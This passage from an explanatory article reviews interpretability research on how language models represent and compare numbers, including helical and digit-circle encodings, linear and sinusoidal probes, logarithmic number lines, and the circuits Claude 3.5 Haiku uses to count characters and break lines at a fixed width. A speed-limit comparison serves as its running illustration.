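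Levy and Geva also gave Llama pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit and asked which was larger. Llama was wrong on 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% that differed in the tens and 8% that differed in the hundreds. A model that compared sizes on a noisy number line would instead mainly confuse numbers that are close together, such as 121 and 124. For speed limits, these errors would mean that a large margin doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

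### Sinusoidal probes

A probe works better if it matches the shape of the data. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe built from sines and cosines and applied to the vectors that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. The probe identified numbers it had not seen in training with near-perfect accuracy in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested, and it consistently did better than linear probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors showed little wave-like structure. That model still made mistakes on only 0.05% of additions, so a model can add well without this structure in its starting vectors.

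In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), the same group, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, tested ordinary sentences about times, medicine and cooking as well as arithmetic prompts. They read numbers from every layer of six models. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and was lowest mainly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work on sentences. A researcher could therefore probably recover both the speed and the limit from a description of a driver, but should train the probe on sentences.

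Waves alone are weak evidence that a model has a usable representation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in the training text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger than the transformer's, but a linear probe could read a number's last digit from it no better than by guessing. With the transformer, the probe scored 85, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

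### Whether the accounts conflict

The helix and the digit circles are largely two descriptions of one structure. The angle 2πa/10 depends only on the last digit of a, so the helix's circle with period 10 is the same as Levy and Geva's circle for the units. The circle with period 100 makes a tenth of a turn for every ten numbers, so it almost matches their circle for the tens, but it moves gradually from 50 to 59, while the tens digit stays at 5 and then jumps to 6. The two positions are never more than nine hundredths of a turn apart, so a probe for one will also detect much of the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

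Whether models also store a number's overall size is less clear. Levy and Geva's failure to read whole numbers doesn't rule this out, because their probe had to find the exact value. GPT-J's line shows that a direction can follow size closely and still be too noisy for exact answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that the competing accounts may describe the same representation in different ways. In measurements of how far apart models place different numbers, the logarithm of a number's size explained 55% to 63% of the variation, and its digit count explained 8% to 15%.

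This is good evidence that models store rough size, but not that size matters more than the digits. Counting a number's digits doesn't identify them, and only 10 of Cacioli's 26 test numbers ended in a digit other than zero, so there was little chance of seeing a cycle of ten. A model can hold both kinds of information at once. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) reports that the directions for size and for odd or even in Qwen2.5-Math were almost at right angles, at 88.8 degrees, although the tests covered only the numbers 1 to 9.

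### What a helix offers for ordering

A circle has no largest number, which is a problem for deciding whether a speed v exceeds a limit L. The following calculation illustrates the problem and does not describe a mechanism found in a model. Addition rotates forwards, so the natural way to compare two numbers is to start at v and rotate backwards by L. The sine of the resulting angle is

sin(2πv/T) cos(2πL/T) − cos(2πv/T) sin(2πL/T) = sin(2π(v − L)/T)

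The left side uses only entries that the two helices contain. The right side is positive for angles between zero and half a turn, and negative for the same angles in the other direction, so it has the same sign as v − L whenever v and L differ by less than T/2. It is zero when they differ by exactly T/2 and has the wrong sign when they differ by between T/2 and T. The cycle then repeats, so at larger differences the sign is correct only by coincidence.

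| Period T | Speed v | Limit L | sin(2π(v − L)/T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 50 | 0.68 | Over the limit: correct |
| 100 | 120 | 50 | −0.95 | Within the limit: wrong |
| 10 | 56 | 50 | −0.59 | Within the limit: wrong |
| 10 | 62 | 50 | 0.95 | Over the limit: correct by coincidence |

The period of 2 doesn't help, because the sine is zero for every pair of whole numbers. Even where the sign is right, the sine is a poor measure of the margin. With T = 100, it peaks at 25 over the limit, so a speed 40 over gives a lower value (0.59) than a speed 12 over.

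A longer period covers larger differences but gives a weaker signal near the limit. At 1 over the limit, the sine is 0.59 for T = 10, 0.06 for T = 100 and 0.006 for T = 1,000, so a little noise could reverse the result for the longest period. A short period therefore has to be combined with a long period or the linear entry. Once one of these has established that the two numbers are close, the short period could determine which is larger. For 52 against 50, for example, the sine with T = 10 is 0.95.

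The linear entry gives the right sign however far apart the two numbers are, and comparison needs less precision from it than addition. An error of 2 in the stored speed would make almost any sum wrong, but it would not change the result of comparing 62 with 50, though it could for 51 and 50. Qwen2.5 seems to use this linear method, although Hindupur and colleagues cite another model that uses a curve to keep lines of text to a set length.

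Digit circles have the same wrap-around problem, since 6 is more than half a turn from 0 in one direction and less than half a turn in the other. A network could avoid it by treating the ten positions as separate cases and comparing tens before units. This would need more neurons than a single subtraction, but GPT-2 already uses many neurons for its cutoff between valid and invalid years.

When Kantamneni and Tegmark included three-digit numbers in their analysis, the numbers' positions along GPT-J's direction of greatest variation jumped between 99 and 100, which suggests that the model stores longer numbers differently. A linear measure of size that works for comparing 62 with 50 might therefore also fail for a driver doing 104 km/h where the limit is 90.

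## Reading a number's size with linear probes

A linear probe for size can find the axis of the helix. If the probe's readings were precise enough, a researcher could recover the speed and the limit separately and compare them without asking the model anything. But the probes are precise only on artificial prompts. They are much less precise on ordinary text, and they work worst for speeds just over the limit.

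### Probing for the logarithm

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Linear regression works badly on values that run from tens to billions, so they trained their probes to predict log₂(x) instead of x. "Linearly" in the title therefore means that the logarithm of the number varies linearly along a direction, so moving a fixed distance along it corresponds to doubling the number.

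The probes' predictions followed the true values closely from the first layer onwards, but at every layer fewer than half came within 1% of the right number. A probe with an extra layer of 256 non-linear units did no better. In Llama 2 7B's first layer, the probe gave similar predictions for numbers with the same digit count, so it was mostly detecting length. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the actual values.

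In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) used the same kind of probe on seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In artificial prompts, they asked the models which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. For Mistral 7B, the probe's median relative error was 2.3% on these prompts and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. If the same errors applied to a speed of 62 mph, half of the readings would fall between about 61 and 63 mph for the artificial prompts, and between about 52 and 74 mph for the scientific papers.

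The lower figure depends on the probe having adapted to the prompts' narrow format. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers have many roles, which the model may represent in different directions. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) reports a similar problem with web text. Bassi and Tomar trained probes to predict a number's order of magnitude, which is coarser than its size. The probes explained more than 93% of the variation in the training examples, but on new examples they explained only 54% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 69% in Qwen3 4B.

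Bassi and Tomar also looked for sparse autoencoder features that track magnitude in the two Gemma models. At each of four layers, they examined the 20 features whose activation varied most with magnitude. Many responded to particular orders of magnitude, but none became steadily more or less active as numbers grew. Searching only through features could therefore miss a direction that a probe would find.

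### Three ways to compare two numbers

Yuchi and colleagues tested three ways of recovering the answer to "Which is larger, a or b?" from a model's activations:

- **Two magnitudes.** One probe predicts log₂(a) at the last token of a and log₂(b) at the last token of b, and the researcher compares the predictions.
- **The ratio.** A probe at the last position of the prompt predicts log₂(a/b), which is positive when a is larger.
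- **The comparison itself.** A classifier at the last position predicts whether a is larger than b.

Comparing two magnitudes became less reliable once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was no better than chance when log₂(a/b) was between −0.2 and 0.2. Predicting the ratio was more accurate at every distance and in every model. The classifier was about as accurate as the ratio probe in three models and much more accurate on close pairs in the other four, although its accuracy also fell as the numbers got closer.

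For a limit of 50 mph, log₂(52/50) is about 0.06 and log₂(60/50) is about 0.26. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of 1.15, so comparing two magnitudes would be useless between 50 and about 57 mph. That range covers nearly half of the lowest penalty band for a 50 limit in England and Wales. Because the probe works in ratios, the range widens as the limit rises, from about 3 mph above a limit of 20 to 7 mph above 50 and 10 mph above 70.

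These speeds are only illustrations, since the test pairs mixed two notations and did not mention traffic. The cutoff of 0.2 is surprisingly high, because a probe with independent errors of about 2.3% should detect a 10% difference most of the time. Presumably the errors were larger in other models or differed systematically between the two notations.

The cutoff is a limit of the probe and not necessarily of the model. Yuchi and colleagues note that language models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, which would be impossible if the models relied on magnitudes as noisy as the probe's. The activations also contain more exact information. With their sinusoidal probes, Štefánik and colleagues recovered the earlier tokens of a multi-token number from its last token, with up to 99% accuracy for the token just before it.

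However, perfect accuracy on plain numbers may depend on the prompt. In Levy and Geva's test, Llama 3 8B was sometimes wrong about pairs that differed in one digit. Cacioli reports that Mistral 7B scored 50% on plain digit pairs because it chose by position. In a second study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B were each right at least 99.9% of the time.

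The ratio probe and the classifier come closer to an over-the-limit feature, but neither proves that the model has made the comparison. The ratio follows from the two magnitudes by subtraction:

log₂(a/b) = log₂(a) − log₂(b)

If the vector at the last position contains both logarithms along separate directions, a linear probe can subtract one from the other, and a classifier can do the same and check the sign. The four models in which the classifier clearly beat the ratio probe provide better evidence of an internal comparison, because there the classifier must have used more than two noisy magnitudes. Yuchi and colleagues presume that these models make such a comparison.

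### The gap between probes and answers

All seven models did far worse when they answered the same questions in words. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons across notations after one worked example, after finetuning (further training) on 8,000 labelled pairs, and after finetuning that also rewarded an accurate probe.

| Model | Probe | Answers after one example | Answers after finetuning | Answers after finetuning with the probe |
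|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

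Some models' answers didn't depend on the numbers. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the right answer in the example, even after the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. More examples improved every model's accuracy, but with up to five examples, the small models were still close to chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, got 94% of all pairs right after one example and 75% to 85% of these close pairs.

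The gap of 39 percentage points between the probes and the models' answers is partly due to unequal preparation. The probes were trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models were given one example. Finetuning the models on the same pairs reduced the average gap to about 5 points, so most of the gap came from the models' unfamiliarity with the task, which a modest amount of training was enough to fix.

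To see whether better internal representations lead to better answers, Yuchi and colleagues added the classifier's error to the quantity that finetuning minimises:

total loss = language modelling loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

This removed 38% of the errors that remained after ordinary finetuning, although Llama 3.1 became slightly worse. The researchers take the improvement as a sign that better representations cause better answers. But the classifier's label also determines the correct answer, so the second term may have helped simply by giving the model more feedback on the same question. The researchers also didn't change a trained model's activations to see whether its answer changed, so the experiment doesn't show what the original models used to answer.

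A model could answer speeding questions incorrectly even if a probe accurately reads whether v > L from its activations, so a wrong answer would not show that the model lacks the information. Experiments on driving models have found a similar gap between what probes can read about vehicle speed and what the models do.

### From one notation to another

A general over-the-limit feature has to work whether the prompt has "50" or "fifty", but a magnitude probe trained on one notation does not necessarily work on another. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary decimals and tested it on scientific notation, it explained 56% of the variation in log-magnitude. A probe trained on scientific notation and tested on decimals explained 34%. A probe trained on both notations explained more than 99.8%.

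So a direction exists that works for both notations, but training a probe on only one doesn't single it out, because many combinations of the probe's thousands of weights fit that data equally well. The model may also represent the two notations separately. Hu and colleagues found that BERT, a 2018 language model, places digits and number words in different regions of its activation space, with the numbers in a similar order within each. A probe that learned the position of one region could give wrong sizes in the other even if the order were identical.

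Single neurons respond in partly similar ways to a number written in digits ("17") and in words ("seventeen"). Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, recorded responses to the numbers 1 to 40 in 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For neurons whose activity peaks at a certain number and falls off on both sides, the correlation between responses to the two notations was 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons in the same models. It was mostly lower in Qwen models.

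Neurons that peak at a particular number could mislead someone looking for a speeding detector. A neuron that peaks at 60 is more active at 60 than at 50, so it would appear to detect speeding in a 50 zone if the test included no speeds above 60, even though it might be inactive at 80. Wu, Zhao and Chen also show that the search method affects which neurons a researcher finds. When they ranked neurons by how closely their activity followed a straight line, they found only neurons that rose or fell steadily. When they used a method that allowed for peaks, they found peaked neurons in every model.

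### The logarithmic number line

Weber's law, from 19th-century psychology, holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size:

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If k is 0.2, a person needs a difference of 10 to distinguish a quantity from 50, but a difference of 20 to distinguish one from 100. Similarly, people take longer to compare two written numbers when the numbers are close together or, for the same difference, when both are large. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) found the same effects in the vectors of several language models. They used the similarity of two numbers' vectors in place of reaction time.

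A logarithmic number line would explain these effects, because equal ratios take up equal distances on it. To look for one, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, gave six models numbers clustered around powers of ten and found the direction of greatest variation in their activations. They then measured the factor by which the gap between clusters grew with each power of ten. This factor would be 10 on an evenly spaced line and 1 on a logarithmic line, where all gaps are equal. It was 1.05 for Mistral 7B, 0.83 for Llama 2 7B and 0.54 for Pythia 2.8B, whose number line was even more compressed than a logarithmic one. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the numbers were poorly ordered along this direction.

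The shape depends on how researchers choose the direction. When AlQuabeh and colleagues fitted the direction to the numbers' raw values, the factor was higher in every model and reached about 15 in Mistral 7B, though with large uncertainty. A probe can therefore stretch a compressed line to fit its training target.

Cacioli measured the distances between models' representations of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, which doesn't require choosing a direction. In Llama 3 8B's best layers, differences between logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while ordinary differences explained 14% to 32%. The logarithm also fitted better in every later layer of Llama 3 and Mistral. These results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose probes also predicted logarithms, although Cacioli presents their work as evidence for a linear scale. Cacioli cautions that any smooth compression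 would give similar results.

Llama 3 made Weber-like errors when Cacioli asked it to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Its accuracy rose from 75% for quantities that differed by 5% to 89% for those that differed by a factor of three. The estimated Weber fraction was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36). Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference. With plain digits, Llama 3 was right 99.9% of the time, so a logarithmic number line doesn't stop a model from comparing 52 with 50 correctly.

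### Why training might produce a logarithmic scale

Efficient coding offers an explanation. It starts from the idea that a system with limited precision should spend most of it on the values it meets most often. Wu, Zhao and Chen derive a number line from this idea. Let p(n) be the frequency of the number n in the training text, and let φ(n) be its position on a line of fixed length. The slope φ′(n) is the amount of room around n. If every position has the same amount of noise, more room makes a number easier to tell from its neighbours. The best line then maximises

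sum of p(n) × log φ′(n), with the sum of φ′(n) fixed at 1

The solution is φ′(n) = p(n), which spaces numbers in proportion to their frequency. If frequency falls as 1/n, integrating gives a φ(n) that grows as log n. The distance in φ from 50 to 100 is then the same as from 100 to 200.

Real text comes fairly close to this condition. Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web pages and found that their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77. By the formula above, position should grow roughly as n^0.23. The best-fitting exponent in the models was about 0.01, which makes the growth almost exactly logarithmic. Efficient coding therefore predicts some compression, but less than Cacioli measured.

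The evidence for this explanation is also only correlational. A direct test would be to train models on text with different number frequencies and check whether their number lines change to match. The derivation assumes that a model represents size by one position on a line, whereas the neurons that Wu, Zhao and Chen recorded have response curves with a mixture of shapes.

### A jump at 100

Other models have a jump at 100 like the one in GPT-J. In the second study, Cacioli measured the distances between six models' representations of the numbers from 70 to 130. Numbers on opposite sides of 100 were further apart than their logarithms predicted. Adding a fixed extra distance for crossing 100 raised the correlation between predicted and measured distances by 0.16 to 0.48. The same adjustment at 150 raised it by only 0.01 to 0.04. A smaller jump appeared at 10.

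The jump seems to come from the extra digit. Cacioli looked for a similar jump in temperatures at about 22°C, roughly where "cold" changes to "hot", and found none. A boundary that matters to people may therefore produce no jump in the number line, and there is no particular reason to expect one at a legal limit of 50.

With a limit of 100 km/h, a probe for speeding could succeed mostly by detecting three-digit numbers. Testing the probe at exactly 100 km/h would reveal this, because 100 has three digits but is not over the limit. Limits of 90 and 110 would also help test for it.

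### Whether the model uses the magnitude

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B uses the magnitudes that their probes recovered. The model correctly added 5678 and 1234 to get 6912. They then replaced the vector at the final digit of 5678 with the vector from the same position in a prompt with 9999. A probe can recover the whole number at that position, so a model that used this magnitude should have answered 11233. Instead it answered 6913, the sum of 5679 and 1234, as if only the last digit had changed. Replacing the vectors at the words after a number had almost no effect on the answer, even though probes could recover the number there too.

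The size of the answer had more influence. When the researchers pushed the activations in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the sum, the model gave a larger number 73% of the time. This shows a causal effect, but only a coarse one, because any larger number counted as a success.

The layers with the clearest number line may not be the ones that most affect how a model compares quantities. Cacioli pushed Llama 3's activations along a magnitude direction while the model compared quantities in different formats. At layer 5, this changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as a random direction did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic order was much clearer, the effect barely exceeded a random direction's. However, the probe that gave this direction fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have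 fitted just as well, and one of them might have had an effect at layer 23.

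## How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps text within a line width

In the experiments so far, the numbers appeared in the prompt. A driver's speed keeps changing, though, and the driver may have to infer the limit from the road. Language models face a similar task in text whose lines are limited to a fixed number of characters, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. To predict the next token, a model has to keep a running count of the characters in the line, infer the unstated limit and check whether the next word would exceed it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025).

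### A line of 50 characters

The main example is a sentence about choosing a metal, split into lines of at most 50 characters. The third line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a newline, which ends the line. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

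Let c be the number of characters so far, w the length of the next word including its space, and L the line width. The model should break the line when

c + w > L

This is the inequality v > L with the line's planned length in place of the speed. Subtracting c from both sides gives w > r, where r = L − c is the number of characters remaining. Haiku uses this second form, first estimating r and then comparing it with w.

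The prompt doesn't specify that the limit L is 50. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. The limit could therefore be anywhere from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would still fit if it were 51 or 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how closely Haiku follows this kind of reasoning, or how it combines the lengths of several earlier lines. Haiku also doesn't receive character counts, because each token is given to it as a code number that doesn't indicate the token's length.

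For broader tests, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Counting the characters

The researchers began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. The features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several layers. Ten of its 10 million features track the number of characters so far in the line. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and for most counts, two are active at once. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the features become less precise, much like a logarithmic number line at larger numbers.

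The ten features are points along a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's layer 2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation. In those six dimensions, the averages lie in order on a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold. Mixing two or three neighbouring features closely approximates the points between them.

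The model's representations of different character counts don't lie on a straight line, yet a linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. The probe alone would therefore have made the representation look simpler than it is. Probes that had to choose one of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters, so the estimate is also less exact than a reader might expect from the 98.5% figure. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers.

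Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. First, a curve can separate neighbouring counts while keeping the vectors about equally long, whereas keeping 150 counts distinct on a straight line would require vectors of very different lengths. Second, an attention head can rotate one curve to line it up with another. With straight lines, the head would in effect multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the limit. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 compares written numbers along straight directions, so not every comparison needs a curve.

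Haiku counts the characters in a line mostly with attention heads in its first two layers. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the previous newline and outputs an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. Later in the line, it attends to recent tokens instead and outputs an estimate of about 40, which it lowers if those tokens are short and raises if they are long. Other heads switch earlier or later. The combined output of five heads in the first layer explained 93% of the variation in the count, and that of 11 heads in the first two layers explained 97%.

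Two experiments showed that Haiku uses this curve. Removing the curve's main directions from an early layer had a large effect on Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average vectors for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Haiku broke the line.

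### Finding the end of the line

Haiku represents the line width with a separate set of features, which are active at newline tokens and depend on the length of the line that just ended. Haiku therefore stores the count at the current token and the limit at an earlier one, and an attention head has to combine them.

A head's attention weights come from comparing two vectors. The head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query, and the vector at an earlier position by another matrix to get a key. The weight is high when the query and the key point in the same direction. In the residual stream, the directions for the count and the width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. Some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the two curves so that the similarity rises to almost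 1 when the count is slightly below the width:

query(c) · key(L) is highest when L − c = d

Here d is a small offset that differs between heads. If d were 5, a count of 45 would match a width of 50, and a count of 95 would match a width of 100. The same head can therefore detect the end of a line at any width. When the count and the width match, the head attends strongly to the earlier newline, which signals that the line is about to end.

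One boundary head isn't enough to determine exactly how many characters remain on the line. The output of one such head was about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. A second head's output varied most between 10 and 20 characters, and a third's between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs forms a curve in two dimensions, with a different point for each number of remaining characters. As before, removing these two dimensions mainly affected newline predictions. Replacing the value in them changed how likely Haiku was to break the line before "aluminum".

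About a third of the way through the model, the boundary heads activate a family of boundary-detecting features. These features respond to the number of characters remaining in the line, whatever the next word is. A similar feature for driving would be active whenever the car is within a few miles per hour of the limit, both at 48 in a 50 zone and at 98 in a 100 zone.

### Checking whether the next word fits

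Near the end of the model, Haiku represents the characters remaining (r) and the length of the next word (w) along nearly perpendicular directions. Both run only from about 1 to 15 here, and their curves are nearly straight. If a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1, the relevant part of the vector is roughly

h ≈ r·a + w·b

A later component can then subtract one from the other with a single weighted sum:

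(b − a) · h = w − r

The result is positive when the word is too long. The hand-built speeding neuron likewise subtracts the limit from the speed. Geometrically, a plane separates the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues derived this plane from average vectors and tested it on real text, where it had an AUC of 0.91. Given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it shouldn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some errors arise because Haiku predicted a different next word.

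In the attribution graph for "aluminum", a feature the researchers call a break predictor makes this comparison. It influences the output more than any other feature in the graph. Its two largest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature. The break predictor raises the score of the newline and lowers that of "aluminum". Break suppressors do the opposite when a word only just fits.

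| Feature | Active when | Effect | Equivalent for a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary detector | Few characters remain, whatever the next word | Activates break predictors | Speed is close to the limit |
| Break predictor | The next word is longer than the remaining space | Makes a newline more likely | Speed is over the limit |
| Break suppressor | The next word only just fits | Makes a newline less likely | Speed is just within the limit |

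The break predictor is closer to an over-the-limit feature than anything in the GPT-2 circuit, because it depends on the difference between two quantities and Haiku handles widths from 15 to 150 characters. However, the researchers averaged its activity over many lines, which could hide differences between widths. They found such differences among the features for the character count. Of three features that are active at about 20 to 45 characters, one responds at all line widths, another mainly in long lines and the third mainly near the end of a line. Haiku also has families of break predictors, so a single one may miss some of the words that don't fit.

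The evidence that break predictors affect the output comes from the attribution graph, while the direct interventions changed the count and the characters remaining. Haiku also doesn't seem to check whether each possible word fits. If it did, the newline would take over the probability of all the words that are too long, and the other words would have the same probabilities as in the text without newlines. The two sets of probabilities are quite different.

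### Text that disrupts the count

Because the count starts at the previous newline, Haiku can get the count wrong if its heads attend to something else. Gurnee and colleagues found that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a new passage in files that list changes to code. Restarting the count can make sense there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to it and Haiku became much less likely to predict the newline.

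They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat but left it the most likely token. A few pairs had a large effect, and most of these, such as ">>" and "}}", are common in code. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the newline's probability more.

The same trick works when Haiku is asked directly which of two pieces of text is shorter. Its answers are consistent with a count that starts after the "@@". A model that uses the most recent speed limit could similarly take the wrong limit from a phrase that usually introduces a new one.

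### Why the features were hard to recognise

Gurnee and colleagues first studied line-breaking with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They had not yet realised that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at newlines. They also began with probes that look for a single direction.

The crosscoder's features helped, but dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines. The researchers could tell them apart only in the artificially wrapped text, where they could measure each feature's activity against the count and the width. Similarly, a feature for exceeding the speed limit could look like a general traffic feature until a researcher varied the speed and the limit.

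In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain why single features rarely reveal a curve. A sparse autoencoder can represent a curve with a small group of features used together, or with many features that each cover one stretch. In practice, autoencoders tend to mix the two, which makes the curve hard to recognise. The ten features in Haiku are an unusually tidy case, and crosscoders of three different sizes divided the count into similar ranges.

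### Line-breaking in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, but they can look for the same curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes tests on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often some of the models predicted a newline where one was due and how much of the variation in character count a linear probe explained at the best layer.

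| Model | Correct newlines | Variation explained by probe | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 86.8% | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 85.2% | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 72.4% | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 74.4% | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7%, depending on size | 36.3% | 6 |

In most of the models, the average vectors for the counts formed a smooth curve, with at least 93% of their variation in three dimensions. Sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also contained features that peak at particular character counts, such as 62 or 69. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often omitted their role in counting.

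Size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, because even the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia 410M. T-Tech suggests that training data matters more. A count that a probe can read isn't enough for accurate newlines either. The probe did slightly better on Pythia 160M than on Pythia 410M, but the smaller model got far fewer newlines right. The study did not intervene on the models' activations, and it covered the count but not the boundary heads or break predictors.

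*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) gives causal evidence for a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked the model for sentences of a given length that end in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the current position with the target length. One head's output peaks fairly early in the sentence, another's in the middle and the third's just before the end. As in Haiku, the vectors for position and length lie on curves that these heads line up.

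The same heads work with limits that the model has to infer. The researchers gave Llama prompts with two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The model stored the length at each string's closing mark and predicted that the third string would end at the same point. When the researchers replaced the activations at those marks with ones from prompts with shorter strings, the model predicted an end close to the shorter length. Its vectors for stated and inferred lengths were also similar. This makes it more plausible that a model could use one mechanism for both a speed limit on a sign and a default limit inferred from the type of road.

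Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output signalled that an end was near. These included the last words of tweets in news articles, where the usual 280-character maximum comes from the platform's rules and not from the surrounding text. This example is the closest to a legal limit, because the model would have to recognise the kind of text and recall the rule. It is weaker evidence than the patching results, because the researchers picked it from the examples with the strongest signal and the model could tell from a tweet's wording that the tweet is about to end, without counting characters.

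### Training a model to follow the curve

If a clear count helps a model break lines correctly, improving the count should improve its line breaking. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's counts already followed a helix at layer 5. Error was measured as the number of characters between the model's first predicted break and the correct place, and removing the three main directions raised the average from 7.6 to 22.5 in lines of 150 characters.

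The researchers trained a small set of extra weights to move the average vector for each count c towards a point on an ideal helix:

target(c) = [cos(2πc/155), sin(2πc/155), c/155]

The researchers chose the period of 155 to match the model's existing curve. This training gave the model no feedback on whether its line breaks were right, but it still reduced the average error across widths of up to 300 characters from 13.5 to 7.3. Ordinary finetuning on correctly wrapped text reduced the error to 4.6, although the two methods were almost equal when the model had at least five earlier lines in its context. The table compares these results with results for other training targets.

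| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| The correct next token (ordinary finetuning) | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Exact count, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle without the straight axis | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |

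The straight line gave more than four-fifths of the helix's improvement, so most of the benefit seems to come from a clearer count rather than the helix's exact shape. The helix helped much less when it was placed in random directions.

The improvement also depended on changes outside the helix. When Todd and colleagues copied only the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original, the error fell from 13.5 to just 12.9. Copying the 1,024 of 4,096 directions in which the two models differed most recovered about two-thirds of the improvement. A researcher who finds a clear direction for speed or for the limit may likewise have found only part of what the model uses.

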